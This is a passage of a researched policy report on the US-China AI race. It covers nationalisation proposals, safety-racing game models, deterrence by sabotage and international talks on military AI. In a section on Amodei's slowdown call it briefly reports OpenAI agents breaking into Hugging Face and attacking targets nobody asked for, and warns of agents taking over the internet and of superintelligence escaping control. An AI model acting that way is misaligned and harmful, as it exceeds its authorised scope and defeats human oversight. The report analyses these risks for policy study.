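7. The project would not create dangers as great as those it prevents. Katzke and Futerman expect it to make war and accidents more likely, and Bego expects closer ties between AI companies and the state to increase distrust abroad.

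The argument works only if every premise is true, so a reader can find each one plausible and still reject the conclusion. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument about 21%. The premises are not fully independent, though, since a person who expects superintelligence soon will probably also expect it to matter in war.

### War, accidents and concentrated power

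In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states know this. They argue that these assumptions, which motivate the race to build superintelligence, also make the race extremely dangerous.

An advantage that large would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. China and Russia could then no longer rely on their ability to strike back, so they would have a strong reason to stop an American project before it was finished. They might attack data centres and chip factories with cyber operations or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Some strategists want to use the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict, though this is weak evidence because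 players do not suffer the consequences.

Better security would not remove the problem. If foreign spies can get into the project, rivals can keep pace and the advantage disappears, but if they cannot, rivals have more reason to attack. China might instead think it can win and therefore not attack, but then the race would be so close that either side could lose it by slowing down for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

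The assumptions behind the argument for racing also make losing control of the system more likely. If AI improved slowly, other states would catch up and nobody would gain a decisive advantage. The argument therefore depends on very rapid improvement, which leaves little time to learn how to control each new system. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also threaten the country that built it.

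Aschenbrenner replies that a government project is the best way to gain time. If the United States had a clear lead and nobody could steal its work, it could use part of that lead to work on safety. He also wants the United States to offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if they give up their own projects. His plan is a reasonable answer to the danger of accidents, but it does much less about the danger of war, because a larger American lead would give China more to fear.

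The sharpest disagreement is about power inside the United States. Aschenbrenner says the American military could already seize control of the country, but laws, courts and generals who would refuse illegal orders prevent it. He trusts these institutions more than company executives, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. Katzke and Futerman fear that the few people in control of a superintelligence could carry out a coup. They might not need the thousands of obedient soldiers that a general would need today. The AI itself would then have to refuse illegal orders, and its designers would have to build in that refusal while working secretly and in a hurry.

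Katzke and Futerman think the two countries can still avoid a race. They model it as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustrative numbers, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If the other side holds back with probability *p*, the expected score is 10*p* for holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for racing. Holding back is therefore better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%.

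This threshold is low because of the scores chosen. If being left behind scored −50 instead of 0, a state would have to be about 86% sure that its rival would hold back before it did the same. A government that believes a Chinese victory would end its independence would assign a score like that, and might well race.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, racing is rational. But if inspections could reduce the 20% to 5%, it would do better to hold back. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether each side can check what the other is doing.

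### Unreliable models and dependence on suppliers

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, objects even to partnerships much less ambitious than the one Aschenbrenner proposes. Its researchers argued in a 2024 paper that commercial language models give attackers new ways into military systems, and that the personal data in these models could help an adversary with surveillance and targeting. They concluded that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data separate from commercial models. The institute also worries that governments will come to depend on a few powerful suppliers.

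Defenders of the Pentagon's approach can reply that it now buys from several companies, and that moving most of its classified work off Claude has shown it can replace a model. This is a fair answer to concerns about dependence on any one developer, but a weaker one when the dependence is on Palantir. It does not answer concerns about unreliability, because models trained in similar ways may share the same weaknesses.

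Supporters of a state project could cite AI Now's complaint in their favor, since a government that owned its model would not need a supplier's permission to inspect or change it. But state ownership would not make the model more accurate, and if the companies' engineers still built it, the government would still depend on them for the next version.

### Distrust abroad

Bego expects foreign customers to become as wary of American companies with close ties to Washington as American officials already are of Chinese companies. She uses "patriotic tech" for companies that openly present themselves as serving national security. In a March 2026 poll she cites, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that the US government could suddenly restrict Europe's access to important technology.

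Anthropic refused the government's terms and was excluded from military contracts, while a company that accepts every demand may lose customers abroad. Bego also warns that governments and companies can become so dependent on each other that both feel pressure to remove safeguards or deploy a harmful system too soon. A government may also feel obliged to rescue a failing company that its armed forces depend on.

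Bego sees advantages in such partnerships too, especially for countries such as South Korea and Israel, which have fewer resources than the two leaders. Karp goes further and treats loyalty as part of what Palantir offers, saying its mission is to "defend the West". Some buyers evidently accept this, since Britain and NATO signed contracts with the company in 2025.

Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round. The company's ties to the Pentagon have therefore not deterred every foreign partner. But Britain, NATO and the Emirates already depend on the United States for their security. Distrust is more likely to affect countries that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers.

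### How well the Manhattan Project comparison fits

The US government owned the Manhattan Project's main factories and the bombs they produced, while companies such as DuPont built and ran much of the project under contract. Frontier AI firms, by contrast, already own their models and employ the people who know how to build them. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this difference and calls his own version of the project "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, because private companies may make parts of a nuclear weapon but may never possess a finished one.

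An AI project would also be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project, which was hidden from Congress and even the vice president, yet still lost important information to Soviet spies. Katzke and Futerman think China could detect an AI project from its energy use, supply chains and construction, or from the movements of well-known researchers. The government might still protect the weights and the most important methods, but an attack is most likely when China knows about a project and cannot copy it.

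At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each took about 0.4% of America's economic output, which would be about $100 billion a year today, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. Large American technology companies invested three times as much in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025, and OpenAI alone raised $122 billion in March 2026. A government AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would therefore add to private investment that is already larger, whereas in 1942 there was no private atomic bomb industry.

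This private capital makes nationalization especially difficult. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and at its latest valuation, OpenAI alone would cost more than the Pentagon's annual budget. Some shareholders are foreign, including the Saudi company Humain, which has a significant minority stake in xAI that it expected to exchange for shares in SpaceX. A president also could not simply seize the companies. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

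A fall in the market would change these calculations. OpenAI first wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion as investors grew more worried about the cost of AI infrastructure. If private money became scarce, the companies would be cheaper to buy and more willing to accept the state as an owner. Washington might then acquire a large part of the industry by rescuing companies, without deciding to start a Manhattan Project.

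## Whether states are in an arms race and what more competitors change

Many proposals for closer ties between governments and AI firms assume that the United States is racing China. A government that believes it is in a race may take risks it would otherwise refuse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials could tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control of an advanced AI system if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

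### What would count as an arms race

In an arms race, two or more states that see each other as possible enemies build up their forces unusually fast, each in response to the other. It is hard to prove that they are responding to each other. Two armies may buy similar software in the same year because it has become cheap, because both watched the same war, or because suppliers lobbied them.

The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is a clear case of an arms race, because anyone who knew the German shipbuilding programme could predict the British one. In 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that Britain would keep 60% more modern battleships than Germany planned to have, and would build two for each one that Germany added to its plans.

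Evidence of a similar link in military AI would include one state's spending rising soon after the other's, or a system designed to defeat the rival's particular forces. Internal planning papers in which planners cite the rival's programme as their reason would be better evidence than speeches. The best evidence would be a state slowing down when its rival did.

An arms race can start even if neither state wants one. The political scientist John Herz called this the security dilemma in 1950. When one state takes a step to protect itself, another cannot be sure the step is defensive, so it prepares for the worst. The first state then takes those preparations as proof that its fears were justified. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

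AI for cybersecurity does badly on the second condition, because a model that helps owners find and repair flaws in their software can also help attackers break in. Anthropic offered Mythos, one of its Claude models, for defensive work. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats and claimed that people were using them as weapons, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. Chen was writing in a state magazine and also accused "hostile forces" of waging a propaganda war with AI, so he may have exaggerated, but his fear is what the security dilemma would predict.

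### American and Chinese decisions since 2025

American leaders often talk about a race. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Xi Jinping talks about AI differently in public, saying in July 2026 that it should always remain under human control. Such statements are weak evidence for or against an arms race, since a politician can invoke a foreign rival to win votes and can talk about cooperation while buying weapons.

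The US government's decisions are less consistent than its slogans. In December 2025 it opened a way to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which it would not have done if it put the race above everything else. By September 2026 it had also held back from harsher measures against chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American models. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, which are used in guided missiles and drones. In November, however, the government announced new chip restrictions. The United States evidently wants to stay ahead in AI, but it weighs that goal against trade and its supply of raw materials.

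The best-documented Chinese reaction concerns chips. Beijing has avoided the H200 chip to develop its own industry, and is spending heavily to become self-sufficient. American export controls, which Washington presents as protective, gave China a strong reason to do this. But chips have civilian as well as military uses, so this reaction is more a matter of industrial policy than of armaments.

The Chinese army has requested tools to find American ships and submarines, but most of its known AI projects are small, and officials also cite the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East as a reason to develop military AI. At the Pentagon, Emil Michael wants American open models partly to compete with Chinese ones. These cases show that the two armed forces are preparing for a possible war with each other, but not that either would spend much less on military AI if the other did.

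Ukraine and Russia meet the test far more easily. Russian jamming led Ukrainian companies to sell terminal guidance, and Russia responded to Ukrainian jamming over Kyiv with drones that steer by camera, according to an adviser to Ukraine's president. These responses often came within months. Scholars usually reserve "arms race" for peacetime, and this is wartime adaptation, but the link between one side's moves and the other's is much clearer than any visible between the United States and China.

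### A model of teams that cut safety to win

An arms race in AI could be dangerous even without a war, because competitors may skip precautions to finish first. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk with simple mathematics. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

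Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by *D*, how careful can the leader be?

1. The leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must make up the lead *D*, so it has to set its own safety just below *s* − *D*.
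2. If it overtakes, its system works with a probability of almost *s* − *D*, and that is also its expected payoff.
3. If it stays behind, the leader's system works with probability *s*. The second team values that outcome at 1 − *e*, so it expects *s*(1 − *e*).
4. Overtaking does not pay if *s* − *D* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*). This simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford safety of *D*/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. Armstrong and his colleagues reach the same result.

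With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster even though every team understands the danger and none wants it. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. Overtaking would give the second team an expected value of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind. When the leader chooses 0.4, both options are worth 0.2 to the second team, so it gains nothing by cutting safety to overtake.

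If enmity (*e*) fell to 0.25 with the same lead, safety would double to 0.8. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to one way of reducing enmity, a promise by companies to share extremely large profits, which would make losing the race less bad.

Adding teams tends to shrink the lead. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, *n* teams divide that range into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length. The lead is the gap between the top two teams, so it averages 1/(*n* + 1), or a third for two teams and a sixth for five. At maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five.

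At lower enmity, a lead beyond a certain size adds no safety, so the average lead can't simply be put into the formula. When *e* is 0.5, for example, a lead of 0.5 already allows complete safety. For that level of enmity, the table uses Armstrong and colleagues' full formulas, with capabilities between 0 and 1.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
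|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest here because a team that does not know it is weak has less reason to gamble. Katzke and Futerman favour inspections as a way to avoid a race. Inspectors checking whether a rival keeps its safety promises might also learn how close it is to success, which could give a team that finds it is behind more reason to gamble.

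More teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 while safety still ranges from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this version, and the winner among five teams is rarely weak.

The model assumes that competitors calculate perfectly, which real people do not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind, and they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The first result fits the model, in which the second team is tempted to do the same. But the experiment was a game with no real disaster at the end,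 so it cannot show how often a company or a government would give in to that temptation.

### Which extra competitors matter

When capabilities are known, only the gap between first and second place matters, so a new team that comes third does not change the leader's safety. Turkey and Iran could both expand their military AI programmes without narrowing the lead in frontier models, and so could most of the 73 countries on the *Global Military AI Tracker*.

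Several American companies, by contrast, compete close to the frontier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind. If the model applies to the real world at all, it fits the rivalry between companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at least as well as the rivalry between states.

However, hostility can matter as much as the number of competitors. A company that loses to a rival loses money, while a government may fear that a foreign victory would end its independence. In the version of the model where everyone's capability is known, two bitter enemies (*e* = 1) face a 67% chance of disaster, the same as five moderately hostile teams (*e* = 0.5). Limiting the race to two superpowers would therefore still leave a high risk of disaster if they were hostile enough to each other.

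More competitors also create a danger unrelated to speed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for everyone. If each of two developers has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe and releasing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. With five developers, it is about 23%. Even a team far behind the leaders adds to this risk, as long as it can eventually build the dangerous system.

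The model fits drones badly. Nobody wins outright, because a better guidance program helps only until the enemy changes its jammers or decoys. In the model, teams are careful only because a disaster would harm everyone equally, but the harm from a faulty drone falls mainly on people near the target, who had no say in how well it was tested.

The criticism applies to much other military software. An article in Lawfare argues that military AI has no finish line, since states keep accumulating dangerous capabilities, and that knowledge about AI leaks quickly to competitors. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models this situation more closely. Its players choose between safe and unsafe development in each of many rounds and share a market according to their speed. But the race in the model still ends once a team completes a fixed number of steps, and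 Russia and Ukraine have no such endpoint.

Armies can still face pressure to drop precautions when there is no prize for finishing first. Späth expects Ukraine to give up human confirmation of drone strikes before long, because speeding up one stage of an attack makes the next slow stage the bottleneck. If so, a third or fourth army in the same war would add to the pressure only by making the fighting faster. It would also bring more suppliers and more combat data.

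In peacetime, additional states can spread a security dilemma from one pair of rivals to another. India has deployed AI surveillance systems along its borders with China and Pakistan. If India improves these systems in response to China, it could alarm Pakistan.

### A lead for democracies, and a slower pace

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued since 2024 that democracies should take the lead in AI and keep it. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, restrict its rivals' access to them and use AI to gain a military advantage. It would then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped competing. In the Wall Street Journal, Amodei (2025) wrote that the incoming Trump administration had a chance to give the United States and the free world a historic advantage. Anthropic later suggested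 that tighter controls on chips and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier models by 2028.

In September 2026, Amodei also called for AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet.

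Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, which Anthropic has committed to do on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where laws hinder such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two could now reduce the risk a great deal.

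He also demanded tougher measures against China, including limits on chip sales and action against smuggling and unauthorised distillation. He believed these measures could slow China enough to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026).

These two aims are hard to reconcile because the plan eventually needs China's cooperation. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote that people who already have resources can withstand a pause, but those still building their careers cannot. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage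 and how a small lead in models would turn into military domination.

In Armstrong's formula, the enmity that matters is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to gamble. If American measures doubled the US lead over China from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled China's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the United States would have no more room for safety than before.

Amodei can reply that China's government already fears an American victory, so further controls would add little to its hostility, while a longer American lead would allow more time for safety work. He also argues that a Chinese lead could give the Communist Party military dominance over democracies. His argument is weakest on how much Chinese hostility depends on American policy, which is hard to measure.

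In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection. He agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of a company that is winning and preparing to go public. Amodei's later proposals partly meet this objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) suggests legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. He still rejects a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

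### Why officials refuse to slow down

Trump dismissed the September appeal and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated fears. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed the need to stay ahead. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes Trump's side.

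Advocates of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing whatever the other does. On this view, the United States must race to avoid defeat if China races, and will win by racing if China holds back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject this description in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that advocates overestimate what victory would bring and that an American decision to race makes China more likely to race as well. If so, the United States can't treat China's behaviour as fixed when deciding whether to race.

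It is also unclear whether the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy, because they learn from American models through distillation and copy methods that American companies have already proved to work. Without this help, China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held each new model back for six months of safety tests, Chinese developers would have to wait for it too, and the real gap might not shrink.

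Limits on the computing power that American companies may use would reduce the lead more. But each improvement needs several times as much computing power as the one before, so a company that gave up a large share of its chips would fall behind less than one might expect.

Officials could answer that these are estimates and that a mistake could be impossible to correct. Spies and published research would keep helping China even if companies delayed their releases, and China is adding electricity generation much faster than the United States. This is a good argument against an open-ended moratorium, which Amodei has not proposed, but a weaker one against a few months of testing before release.

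Beijing does not want to slow down either. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that scaremongering, confrontation and ruthless rivalry would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Brussels Times opinion piece *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* argues that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the competition while America still leads. Xi and Trump agreed in September on a line for reporting AI incidents, but Xi did not agree to slow down, so each government can now justify its refusal by pointing to the other's.

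### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to use threats to restrain the race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain total dominance through AI, and that each has ways to stop a rival from doing so. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

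According to "Superintelligence Strategy", a state would first spy on its rival's AI projects. If one of them seemed likely to produce a decisive advantage, the state could disrupt it covertly, for example by interfering with a training run or a data centre's power supply. If that failed, it could threaten to attack the data centre and eventually do so. Because each government would know this in advance, none would try to pull far ahead of the others. To keep such a conflict limited, the paper recommends that governments explain which steps would provoke which response and build data centres far from cities.

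The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest when a state has to decide when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but nobody knows how much computing power or which test result would show that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, so a government might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage may also only delay a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

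Supporters can reply that sabotage does not have to be certain for the threat of it to work. A government that sees even a moderate chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars has a reason to be cautious, and a year's delay might allow time for negotiations. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed that such sites are vulnerable. But Iran attacked them during a war, so the strikes don't show that fear of sabotage restrains anyone.

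The plan could also create its own security dilemma. If a government protects its data centres better against thieves and terrorists, they also become harder for a rival to sabotage, and the rival may conclude that the government is preparing to pull ahead in AI. This kind of deterrence requires each side to leave its most valuable AI projects somewhat vulnerable to sabotage, which few governments would knowingly do.

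### Doubts about the race itself

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit the usual definition of an arms race. He reasoned that armed forces were spending too little on it, and that AI is a technology with many uses rather than a countable weapon like a battleship. He still worried that armed forces afraid of falling behind might put systems into service before testing them properly, and that machines could speed up fighting until people lost control of it.

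Scharre's point about scale has held up quite well in the American budget. The 2027 request for Maven and the Joint Fires Network is only one part of the Pentagon's AI spending, but at a small fraction of one per cent of the whole budget, it is tiny compared with what a country in a classic arms race spends on its main weapon. However, the United States has since used AI to plan a large bombing campaign, and Ukraine has bought AI-guided drones by the thousand. A critic could also say that spending is a poor measure for software, since private investors pay most of the cost of frontier models. Scharre's warning about testing applies whether or not the competition is called an arms race. The Pentagon has cut its central testing staff while rushing to adopt AI, which would be risky even without competition from China.

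Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge who studies the risks of frontier AI, goes further and has called the race a dangerous fiction. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He thinks American companies are the ones racing, mainly against each other. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that makes the same case and adds that many prominent people who promote the idea of a race benefit from it through investments or looser regulation.

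Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper co-written with Ó hÉigeartaigh, traces the story of an AI race through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the story in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese global dominance the "single greatest risk of AI". Wang, one of the three proponents of deterrence by sabotage, is among the executives who have promoted it for years. Schmidt also has an interest in military AI, because one of his ventures makes the Hornet drones that Ukraine uses. A commercial motive is a reason to ask for evidence from people without a financial stake, though it does not make an argument wrong.

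Others see a real contest between the American and Chinese governments. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that China's leaders know where they are behind and are mobilising vast national resources to catch up with and overtake the United States. A working paper from the Hoover Institution at Stanford University (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. China's spending on chips and its army's interest in American submarines make it hard to argue that Silicon Valley invented the rivalry.

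Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument still holds against this objection if read narrowly. A country can modernise its army and build up its chip industry without trying to be the first to reach superintelligence, and most of the evidence about China concerns these ordinary goals. The argument would be harder to defend if Chinese leaders began funding a crash programme for superintelligence and keeping its results secret. They might do so because they believed American talk of a decisive victory, in which case the fiction of a race would have helped to cause one.

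## International agreements on military AI and who accepts them

The incident line that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 belongs to one of five sets of talks on military AI. The talks differ in what they cover and who takes part, and most cannot bind anyone.

| Talks | What they cover | Who takes part | Whether they can bind states |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | All military AI | About 80 governments, with companies and researchers | No |
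| Political Declaration | All military AI | States that endorse a text the United States wrote | No |
| UN General Assembly | All military AI | 193 members, voting by majority | No, but it can open treaty negotiations |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Autonomous weapons | 128 member states, deciding by consensus | Yes, a new protocol would bind the states that ratify it |
| US-China talks | AI incidents and human control | Two governments | Only if they sign a binding agreement, which they have not done |

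### The voluntary texts

The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023, South Korea and Singapore hosted the second in 2024, and Spain hosted the third in February 2026. According to Horowitz and Kahn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, about 60 countries endorsed each of the first two closing documents, but only 35 endorsed the third, "Pathways to Action". Grantland and colleagues report that 85 countries attended the 2026 summit. Neither the United States nor China endorsed its closing document. The American refusal was the bigger change, because China had already declined to endorse the 2024 text.

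The document's recommendations are modest. According to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, they include complying with international law and recording how the military makes decisions when it uses automated weapons, so that someone can be held responsible. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that, according to several delegates, tensions between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. That may explain why American allies held back. The Trump administration had its own reasons, having complained in its AI plan that "too many" international efforts promote "burdensome" regulation. A Chinese analyst cited in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* says that Beijing doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use".

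The United States published its Political Declaration on the last day of the first REAIM summit. Britain, Canada, all EU states, Japan, South Korea and Turkey have signed it. It is more specific than the summit texts, stating for example that military AI should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". But those personnel work for the armed force that owns the system, so the clause gives other countries no right to inspect the system. The Pentagon is also short of staff for this work, as vacancies in its responsible-AI office show.

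### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly votes on weapons resolutions twice, first in its disarmament committee and some weeks later in full session, so there are two totals for the 2025 resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. The committee approved it on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained, as did Argentina, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

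A yes vote committed a government to little. The Assembly encouraged further discussion and asked the members of the weapons convention to finish a list of possible elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026 the committee went further, and 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, according to an International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines, so a government can vote yes and still oppose a treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained. A year later all five argued for a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of reporting by the *Guardian*.

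Opposition can be just as hard to interpret. On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so their votes are poor evidence that they want software to make those decisions. They may have objected to the reference to the "total elimination" of nuclear weapons, or to any instruction from the Assembly about their arsenals.

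### The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Any member can block a decision. Members have not agreed to a new restriction on any type of weapon for about 30 years, though they did agree in 2003 on rules for clearing unexploded munitions.

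Existing law requires armed forces that use autonomous weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Some governments think these rules are enough. But according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A commander can hardly judge whether an attack is proportionate without knowing its target. The ICRC therefore wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

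In November 2023 the convention's members asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours amending the text and had removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement could also have affected systems such as Maven and Lavender. These only propose targets to people, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would have little effect on them.

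The review conference that followed, from 16 to 20 November, ran into the early hours of the 21st. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, and around 100 states supported such rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia had acted in bad faith while the Americans looked for a compromise. The American compromise reportedly involved spending five years on agreeing a mandate.

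The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that members settled on the word "develop" because some delegations rejected "negotiate". WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives the agreed word as "elaborate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while campaigners called it "watered-down". Both descriptions are fair, because the experts may now write an instrument instead of a list of elements, but Russia or any other member can still block the result in 2028.

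### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China reached their first understanding on military AI in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the Chinese summary echoed the American one. The agreement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although Grantland and colleagues describe it as an agreement on autonomous weapons. The public statement did not define human control or create a way to check it, and no follow-up is publicly known.

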